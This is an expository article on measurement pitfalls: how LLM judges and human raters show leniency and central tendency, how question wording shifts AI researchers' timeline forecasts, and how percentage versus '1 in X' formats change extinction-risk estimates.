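People's default answers can distort yes/no comparisons too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers items with more than one reasonable answer. Suppose 40 of 100 comments could fairly be called either toxic or not, and people who must choose call 36 of them "not toxic". A judge that gets the 60 clear comments right but calls all the unclear ones toxic agrees with people on 64 comments, while a judge that gets 10 clear comments wrong but calls all the unclear ones "not toxic" agrees on 86.

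Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge picked by the usual way of checking agreement performed as much as 34% worse than the one picked by their approach.

Another option is to test judges without human scores. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, argue that comparisons with a few experts favour models that share those experts' response styles. They asked five models to score news summaries, then replaced some of the names with invented ones and asked again. All five models detected the damage. Three lowered their scores from high to moderate, and two from moderate to much lower.

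The benchmark tests whether a judge scores texts with planted errors below the originals. This keeps the experts' rating habits from affecting the results, but a judge that detects planted errors may still rank ordinary answers poorly.

### Rating workers whose true performance is known

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, used a 2024 experiment with known correct scores. Crowd workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. Other participants rated each worker from 0 to 100, with instructions to estimate the percentage of all 100 images that the worker got right. They saw the worker's result on one random page and the average and spread of all workers' results.

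Some raters, chosen at random, also learned that the worker would receive $1 plus up to $2 more, depending on the rating. Rilke and Sliwka gave the language model GPT-5-mini the same information and instructions.

The best possible rating is closer to the average of 42.5% than the result on the page is, because a worker who got 8 out of 10, for example, may have had an easy page or some luck. Rilke and Sliwka worked out the best rating for each page result by comparing page results with workers' actual performance. The table shows the average ratings implied by their fitted equations.

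| Result on the page | People, no bonus | People, bonus | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 10 | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| 4 out of 10 | 41 | 51 | 41 |
| 8 out of 10 | 64 | 74 | 62 |

The bonus raised people's ratings by 9.7 points and had no effect on the model's. The model's ratings were nearly the best possible. Without a bonus, people also used the page results sensibly on average, but individuals differed widely. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 99% for the model.

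After adjustment for how misleading each page was, the model's error was 8.9 points smaller than people's when they had no bonus and 12.6 points smaller when they had one. About 70% of the model's advantage remained without a bonus to make people lenient, so much of it came from consistency. Averaging several people's ratings would remove much of the inconsistency, but not the leniency caused by the bonus, because the raters shared it.

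The experiment also shows that scores near the middle aren't always biased. A rating of 62 for a worker who got 8 out of 10 is the right response to limited evidence, though it may look like central tendency.

### Ratings without a clear standard

The same model clustered its ratings when the scale was vague. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the workers on a five-point scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", and it gave 56.5% of them the middle score, "Meets Expectations". When the researchers defined each score as covering a fifth of the workers, the clustering disappeared.

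Defining the scores helped much less when there was no objective measure of performance. Rilke and Sliwka had the model rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. On the vague scale, the model gave about 60% of them the middle score. With the scores defined as fifths, it chose the middle score less often but put only 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth. Rating five executives at a time raised that share to 0.8%.

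These ratings resemble those in the company studies that Rilke and Sliwka review, where managers rarely used the lowest two of five scores and most often chose the middle score or the one above it. The researchers suggest that the model learned this pattern from human writing, but they didn't test that explanation.

For job applications, the results were in between. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them. The copy was lenient when it rated applications one at a time on the vague scale. When it rated five together and the scores were defined as fifths, it gave each score about 20% of the time. Some of the leniency may have been justified, since an application that a model writes to be in the bottom fifth may be better than a real application in the bottom fifth.

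Apart from the job applications, the study's ratings were of people's work rather than AI outputs, and it used only one model. The size of the bonus effect is unlikely to carry over to ratings of AI outputs, because no worker's pay depends on the score of a chatbot answer. Estimating a percentage from one page is also much simpler than checking a legal summary. The effect of vague labels is more likely to carry over. If a person and a judge each give the middle score to 60% of outputs, they will both choose it for 36% of outputs by chance.

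### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for central tendency in scores on a screening test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing 11:10, and clinicians score it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers had four general-purpose models, all since superseded, score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. They compared these scores with human scores and those of a vision model trained on clock drawings.

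GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the trained model's 91%. But this measure treats one-point errors as agreement, and GPT-5 made many of them at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5.

Some pull towards the middle is unavoidable, because a rater who misjudges a 5 can only score it too low. The comparison with the trained model is therefore more informative. For each one-point rise in the human score, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.049 points less than the trained model's, a difference of only about a quarter of a point over the whole scale.

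Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to avoid extreme scores. GPT-5's scores at the bottom of the scale fit this explanation. It gave the lowest score, 0, to 35% of the drawings that people had scored 0 but to only 2% of those they had scored 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but rarely used the lowest score.

At the top of the scale, however, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. A judge that was only reluctant to give a 5 would still give it more often to the drawings people scored higher, so GPT-5 seems to have used different criteria for a good clock than people did.

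The researchers also tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt.

| Prompt | Average error in points | Correct for drawings people scored 0 | Correct for drawings people scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Scoring guide and 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Scoring guide without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped mainly at the top of the scale, perhaps because they showed the model what people look for in a 5. The researchers removed the clinical terms in case medical language was making the model cautious, but this made the scores worse.

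Noise in the human scores can also make a judge's scores look too close to the middle. The essays with the highest human scores include some that were scored too high by chance, so even an accurate judge will tend to score this group lower than the humans did. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below.

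To check for this problem, the study used English essays that two people had scored. It sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the automated judges' scores with the other person's. The pull towards the middle remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Automated judges therefore do show central tendency in some tasks, but an evaluator can't assume that they will in any given one.

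### Severity that depends on the question

A judge can be strict on one question and lenient on another. *Rating the Raters* placed nine models on a Rasch scale fitted to human ratings of hate speech. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to label comments as hateful. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less (correlation 0.52).

Correcting for each model's general severity wouldn't be enough to make its ratings match human ratings. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more often than their general severity predicted, but they usually rated comments as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide less often than it predicted.

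High agreement doesn't prove that a scale works, because the models also agreed strongly with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the answer options for that question didn't work as intended. The estimated thresholds between the options were out of order, so a higher option didn't consistently indicate a more violent comment.

### The choice of grading scale

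*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the scores that 12 graduate students and six models gave the same 150 items on three scales. It measures agreement between the students' average and the models' average with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, like weighted kappa, falls when the two sets of scores differ in average or spread. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

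The evidence against the 0-to-10 scale is stronger than the evidence that 0 to 5 is better than 0 to 100. The 0-to-10 scale had the lowest agreement on five of the six benchmarks. The 0-to-5 scale had the highest on four, but 0 to 100 had higher agreement for judging whether sentences had similar meanings (0.928 compared with 0.905), and 0 to 10 had higher agreement for open-ended chatbot answers (0.570 compared with 0.517). Each benchmark had only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain.

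The raters could give fractional scores such as 3.5, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than the number of options. Its results may not apply to a Likert item that allows only whole numbers. Greater agreement between people and models doesn't show that either group's scores were more accurate.

The results also show why an evaluator should report more than the average error. On the 0-to-5 scale, human and model scores differed by an average of about 10% of the scale for both sentence similarity and news summaries, but the intraclass correlation was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.582 for summaries. The summaries probably differed less in quality, so a gap of the same size obscured more of the differences between them.

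### Designing a human baseline

Published human baselines often lack basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and of these, one reported the time limit and one reported the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

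When people's scores are used to compare human and AI work, the same raters should score both, so that their severity affects both equally. The benefit depends on how much raters differ in severity. The two trained raters of the English essays differed by an average of about 1% of the scale, but in PRISM, raters' offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100. If one PRISM rater scored all the human work and another scored all the AI work, their difference in severity alone would typically create a gap of about 15 points.

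Raters should also not know whose work they are rating, although none of these studies tested this by comparing blind and unblinded ratings of the same work. The closest evidence is the bonus experiment, in which raters scored the same result 9.7 points higher when they knew that the rating affected someone's pay. Raters who know who wrote an answer might be similarly generous to people, or biased for or against AI. Removing names may not be enough if raters recognise a chatbot's style, so an evaluator could ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each answer.

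The evidence is better for having several people score each item. In the grading-scale study, the average of 12 students' scores from 0 to 5 had a reliability of 0.957. The standard formula for averaging ratings implies a reliability of about 0.65 for one student, 0.85 for three and 0.90 for five, so most of the gain comes from the first few raters.

Finally, evaluators should report the spread of scores beside the mean. The person who scored three outputs 3, 4 and 5 and the judge that scored them 2, 4 and 6 have the same mean, but the judge's standard deviation is twice as large. Showing the judge's scores for the outputs at each human score also helps, as this revealed errors on clock drawings that could not be seen from the 92% figure. No study here tested whether such reporting leads evaluators to choose better judges, but it requires no new ratings.

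## AI researchers' capability forecasts: how the form of the question changes the dates

Forecasts about AI can take decades to check, so the best evidence about forecasters' answering habits comes from asking similar people the same question in different forms. The research group AI Impacts has done this in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016.

The first survey had 352 respondents, the 2022 survey 738 and the 2023 survey 2,778. All had recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a 2024 survey whose results had yet to appear. The central question is when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

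### Two ways to ask for a date

The surveys ask about each milestone in one of two forms:

- A fixed-year question gives the years and asks for the chances: how likely is this within 10, 20 and 40 years?
- A fixed-probability question gives the chances and asks for the years: how many years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this?

Each form goes to a random half of the respondents, who keep it for the whole survey to avoid confusion. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their paper on the first survey, that the forms are logically equivalent. Both ask for points on the same curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has been reached by each year. But respondents gave later dates when answering fixed-year questions.

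The same effect appeared in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any processing. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20, but when they were asked how likely it was within a given number of years, the median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40.

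### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two forms, the researchers turn each person's three answers into a complete curve. Suppose Ann answers the fixed-probability question and Bill the fixed-year question, and both give the median answers from 2023. Ann says 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Bill says a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

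The researchers use a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers. The shape determines how the curve bends, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. A computer searches for the pair that minimises

(curve − answer)² summed over the three points,

where both are probabilities. For Ann, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years come close, giving 10.5%, 51.1% and 89.1% at her three dates. For Bill, the same shape with a scale of 32 years gives 11%, 26% and 52%. His curve is therefore roughly Ann's, stretched to almost twice the length.

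| Years from the survey | Ann's curve | Bill's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 51% | 30% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% |

Finally, the researchers average everyone's curves by taking the mean probability at each date. In Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the average 2023 curve reached 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probability group and 34 years for the fixed-year group. The average of all the curves reached 50% in 2047, after 24 years.

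A gamma curve can't always fit a respondent's three answers exactly. One respondent in Adamczewski's analysis gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that matched all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean changed it much more. The gap between the question forms is already present in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it.

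### Whether hedging explains the later dates

In a regression on the 2016 answers about high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues found that fixed-probability questions gave dates about 29% nearer than fixed-year questions, after controlling for the respondent's background. The region where respondents had studied mattered far more, as those who went to university in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as those who studied in Asia.

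The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) concluded that fixed-year questions consistently gave later forecasts. Levermore (2023), who scored some of these forecasts, disagreed. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that the fixed-year forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of his five, transcribing speech, should count as earlier, because the fixed-year group gave it a 65% chance within ten years and the other group gave it 50%.

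A fuller count supports AI Impacts' general point but not the word "consistently". For 28 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probability group said the chance would reach 50% within ten years. The fixed-year group was more pessimistic about 20 of these, equally optimistic about five and more optimistic about three. Only 24 to 52 people answered each task question, split between the two forms, so a reversal for a single task may be due to chance.

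Hedging could explain part of this pattern. If people who give percentages lean towards 50%, they will understate the chance of events they consider almost certain, so their forecasts for those events will look late. The poker forecasts fit this explanation. The fixed-probability group expected a 90% chance within five and a half years that AI could win the World Series of Poker, while the fixed-year group gave only a 70% chance within ten years. The fixed-year forecasts were later for all 13 tasks forecast to reach an even chance in less than ten years.

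Drift towards 50% can't explain both the poker forecasts and the forecasts for distant milestones. For distant milestones, it would raise the fixed-year group's percentages and make its forecasts look early, but in 2016 that group gave only a 3% chance of automating every occupation within 50 years, while the fixed-probability group put a 10% chance 50 years away.

The dates may differ partly because doubt is easier to express in one form than the other. A person who suspects that something will never happen can write 0% or 1% for every year. The fixed-probability question asks when the chance will reach 90%, which presupposes that it eventually will. Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never" or "infinity", which the researchers entered as 100 million years, but others may have named a date they didn't believe in. The numbers in the questions may also act as anchors, since mentioning 10, 20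 and 40 years suggests a range to think about. The surveys didn't test either explanation, and Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which form is more accurate.

### All tasks or all occupations

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves the dates much further. Some respondents were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50%.

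| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Researchers expect the full automation of occupations to come later than machines that can do every task better than people. This is odd, because such machines could presumably do every task in any occupation, including a surgeon's. Adamczewski's 2023 medians show the gap in both forms of question.

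| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The preceding questions may have influenced the answers. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for this last occupation and 90 years away for all occupations. People may have anchored on the number they had just given. They may also have been reasoning correctly, because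 all occupations can be automated only when the last one can. In that case, the people asked about all tasks made the mistake, by not thinking of the hardest task.

In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave AI researchers' work an even chance of being automated within 50 years, while the people asked about every task at once said 40. So a single, familiar occupation seemed harder to automate than all tasks together. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" doesn't.

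Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that asking about occupations may make people think of physical work, or of employers adopting AI, even though the question asks only about feasibility. A hospital, for example, may keep its surgeons long after a machine could do better. The jobs that respondents in 2023 expected to be automated last give little support to the suggestion about physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science and then healthcare.

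The instructions differed too. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption only when answering the question about tasks. People who expected a war or a ban on AI research could therefore have given later dates for occupations without contradicting themselves. But they would have had to expect a lot of disruption to account for a difference of 69 years.

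Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. The surveys always changed the wording, the preceding questions and the instruction together, so their data can't separate these explanations. A survey organiser could separate them by asking some people about all occupations without the warm-up questions, and asking others to name the hardest task before they give a date for all tasks. If the gap closed, the preceding questions would be the likely cause, and if it stayed, the next step would be to ask respondents what they had pictured.

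### A mathematical milestone that came early

The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November.

Grace and colleagues published only a combined forecast for this milestone. The closest forecast with a separate median for each form of the question dates from 2016. It is about AI routinely and autonomously proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, including coming up with the theorems.

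| Form of question | Chance by 2026 | Chance by 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 10% | 50% |
| Fixed-year | 5% | 40% |

Whether AI has reached this milestone depends partly on what counts as "routinely". There is a good case that it has, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. Almost all the respondents in Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) had answered before that date.

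If the milestone counts as reached, both groups had thought this very unlikely. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The fixed-probability group's penalty is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and the fixed-year group's is (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90. The fixed-probability group did slightly better, but the two groups had only 31 people between them, and one event can't establish which form of the question is more accurate.

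The miss doesn't show that hedging lowered the forecasts either. A researcher who believed the chance was 5% and one who believed it was 40% but wrote 5% to avoid sounding foolish would have given the same answer. Sincere forecasts can also be wrong, and events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. Hedging towards 50% would have raised the forecasts and made them look better now. To blame hedging, a researcher would need evidence of a gap between what people believed and what they wrote, or at least a pattern of errors over many milestones.

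In February 2023, Levermore used the 2016 fixed-probability forecasts for all 32 tasks to check whether the researchers generally named dates that were too late. By his estimate, the forecasts implied that about nine tasks should have been achieved by then, and he judged that ten had been. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.21, and multiplying or dividing all the predicted times until achievement by 1.5 made it worse. The researchers therefore didn't generally name dates that were too late, at least for the first few years.

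This is only modest evidence of skill. Someone who knew that ten tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. Levermore also had to judge which tasks had been achieved, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He couldn't easily score the fixed-year forecasts, because their earliest date was 2026. That date has now passed, so a researcher could compare the accuracy of the two question forms over all 32 tasks.

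### Three scenarios for 2030

The choice of answer options can also shape a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and other forecasters called LEAP. In a survey published in November 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

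Critics objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI could complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a working day, and write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected AI to stall had no lower option to choose. The label "slow" might also have anchored panellists, leading them to treat this scenario as the least progress that could reasonably happen.

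One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author thought the panel could understand this, and said the question wasn't meant to measure extreme possibilities, which other survey questions covered better. Adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and could have made people answer less carefully. The author also reported that some people had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

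The reply answers the complaint that no scenario matched some panellists' beliefs, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. Unsure panellists may have favoured the moderate scenario because it was in the middle, much as raters fall back on the midpoint of a scale. An experiment could give half the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. If this moved predictions away from "rapid" as well as from "slow", the options were influencing people's expectations. AI's actual progress since 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because the complaint is that the question couldn't record certain beliefs, whether or not they were correct.

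The institute also made a mistake in reporting the answers. It described the predicted vote shares as probabilities, for instance as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. This person will answer 30% for slow progress, though they are sure that moderate progress will win the vote. Another panellist may be 60% confident of a dramatic breakthrough that would lead 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and expect only 5% to choose it otherwise. The best prediction of the vote share is then

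0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%,

which is close to this person's 60% but isn't the same thing. The vote share depends both on what people expect to happen and on how much they expect the panel to disagree about it afterwards.

The author at first defended the use of probabilities because no objective test can determine which scenario best matches reality, and judging forecasts by the panel's later opinion makes it possible to reward good ones. That is a reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. In early December 2025, the institute changed both the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Only the description had been wrong, so the correction required no new data.

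The author also said that the panel was running tests of question framing and would publish the results. No published test seems to have varied the three scenarios, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown. The institute has found a much larger effect of format in forecasts of human extinction, where respondents gave very different answers when asked for percentages than when asked for "1 in X" chances.

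### What random assignment and averaging can fix

Because respondents were randomly assigned a question form, the difference between 17 and 34 years can't be due to optimists preferring one form. But it doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe, or whether either is accurate. It also doesn't show how any individual would have answered the other form.

Asking the same people again could fill this gap. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted participants in the 2016 survey three years later and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. A similar study could switch each person to the other form of the question after a few weeks, then show them any contradiction and ask which answer they stand by. If most people abandoned their fixed-year answers, that would be a reason to give those answers less weight.

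Averaging the forms, as AI Impacts does, keeps the headline date from depending entirely on which question the organisers chose. It reduces the error if one form makes dates too early and the other makes them too late. If both forms make dates too late, the average is also too late, and if one form is accurate, averaging it with the other adds error. The equal weights reflect ignorance about which form is better, rather than evidence that they are equally good.

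Averaging works better for tracking change, because a steady bias shouldn't create a trend as long as each survey uses the same questions and weights. The forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the form of the question can't explain this. The fixed-year group gave the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, which was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

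Adamczewski averages the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight. His combined forecast, which also uses medians and more flexible curves, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Averaging is reasonable if people understood the two questions the same way and only the wording pushed their answers apart. If one group was thinking about what machines could do and the other about when employers would use them, 2073 is an average of dates for two different events.

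Reporting each form of the question separately avoids this problem and shows readers how much the wording matters, but they may still quote only one result. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. He argues that one number will spread whatever the researchers do, so they should choose it carefully and preferably give a range instead of a single year.

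AI Impacts treats its two distinctions inconsistently. It publishes separate headline dates for tasks and occupations but combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, reporting the split between 17 and 34 years only in the body of the paper. A summary could list all four dates beside the combined ones in a single line. Readers could then see that the 2047 forecast depends on asking about tasks and on giving equal weight to two groups whose answers differ by a factor of two.

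## Extinction risk as a percentage or as "1 in X"

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. The graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance that humans will be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI will have caused human extinction by then.

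The institute then asked the same graduates to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. It gave them ten example probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The graduates' median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, according to the institute's report on the tournament.

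The table compares these answers with the medians from the tournament, where people answered in percentages. The institute summarised the tournament in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Group and format | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
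| Graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The difference matters to anyone who uses such numbers to set priorities. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

The survey of graduates also asked for the year in which humans will go extinct. The median answer was 2500, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. If the risk were the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would mean a chance of about 11% by 2100. If the risk by 2100 were instead 1 in 15 million, reaching an even chance would take around 800 million years. The median year therefore fits the percentage estimate much better than the "1 in X" estimate, but it may not be a considered forecast either. One reader suggested that people pictured a disaster and gave its date, but the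 survey didn't ask for reasons.

### The format and the examples

Two things changed between the graduates' answers: the format and the ten examples. Either could have moved the median.

The examples may have acted as anchors, since 1 in 15 million is close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest remaining number. Karger said these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

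People can also learn from examples. A graduate who answered 5% may not have realised that this is 15,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. If the comparison made the graduate reconsider, the second answer better reflects what they believe.

The format could matter even without examples. People mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, in polls and weather forecasts, while they see "1 in X" chances for lotteries and freak accidents. Karger cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. She seems to have picked a number that sounded low for a percentage.

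Whole-number percentages are also too coarse for small chances. *The Improbability Scale* proposes measuring them by −log₁₀(probability), so that each extra point makes an event ten times less likely. On this scale 5% is 1.3, being struck by lightning within a year is 5.4, 1 in 15 million is 7.2, and winning the Powerball lottery is 8.1. The lowest chance someone can give in whole percentages, other than zero, is 1%, which is 2 on the scale.

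Older research on ratios doesn't explain the drop. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge a rare event less likely when its chance is written as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. If "1 in" makes a chance feel smaller, people shouldn't need an enormous X to say that extinction is unlikely, so this effect would raise their estimates of the risk.

Readers of the institute's announcement proposed an experiment that would separate the two explanations. One group would answer in percentages after seeing tiny percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and a second group would answer with "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gave tiny chances, the examples would be responsible. No published study seems to have run this experiment for extinction risk. The test with the shortened list shows that examples matter, but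 not how much of the drop would remain without them.

Neither kind of change always has a large effect. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* randomly varied the reference values, the units and the way of entering an answer when people predicted the results of three economics studies. The forecasts generally changed little, though a wider slider had some effect. However, forecasts of economics results rarely involve numbers as small as 1 in 15 million.

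### Whether experts and superforecasters would change their answers

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected smaller effects in both groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of nearly a million, their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

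Using percentages doesn't seem to have stopped the tournament's superforecasters from giving tiny chances. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. For extinction from natural causes by 2100, it was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. They could have given a similarly small number for AI by 2100, so their 0.38% probably isn't just the smallest percentage that came to mind.

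The experts' figure is harder to defend on these grounds. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median estimate started at 6% and ended at 3%. They may have stayed near the numbers they had read, though superforecasters had the same material and gave much lower estimates.

Experts and superforecasters also gave dates for extinction, and these fit their percentages. According to Williams, the experts' median date for a 5% chance was 2080, and the superforecasters' was 2250. But the question fixed the probability at 5%, so the answers can't show whether someone would prefer to say "1 in a million".

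### Answering 50% to mean "I don't know"

Three habits in answering probability questions could have raised the graduates' percentages. The best known is answering 50% without believing that the chances are even. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found a surplus of 50s in answers to open-ended probability questions and argued that many people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. These answers are similar to the face-saving "neither/nor" answers in the British survey described earlier.

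Answers of 50% from people who have no idea distort a mean far more than a median. Suppose 70 people think the chance of a disaster is 1% and 30 have no idea and say 50%. The mean is 15.7%, but the median is still 1%. The institute reported medians, so a minority of people answering 50% because they have no idea can't account for a figure of 5%.

Such answers can easily mislead, as one survey shows. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it is that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience, meaning an inner point of view with perceptions and feelings. The mean answer was 55% among the researchers and 57% among the public. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that both groups were unsure, because the answers were close to 50%.

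The averages were close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 31 points among the researchers and 28 among the public. Numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29. If everyone had been unsure and answered between 40% and 60%, it would have been at most 10. Many respondents must therefore have leaned strongly one way or the other, and a mean near 50% mostly reflects disagreement between them.

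Dreksler and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their forecasts, on a scale that labelled 50% "somewhat confident". The medians were 51% and 52%. Some people who answered near 50% may have meant that number, and others may have just picked the middle label.

### Rounding

Most people also round. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari found that rounding was widespread in a large survey of older Americans, and that some people rounded much more coarsely than others. They suggest inferring each person's rounding habit from all of that person's answers, then treating each answer as a range. If someone only uses multiples of 10, an answer of 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%, but the same answer is probably more exact if the person also gives answers such as 7% and 12%.

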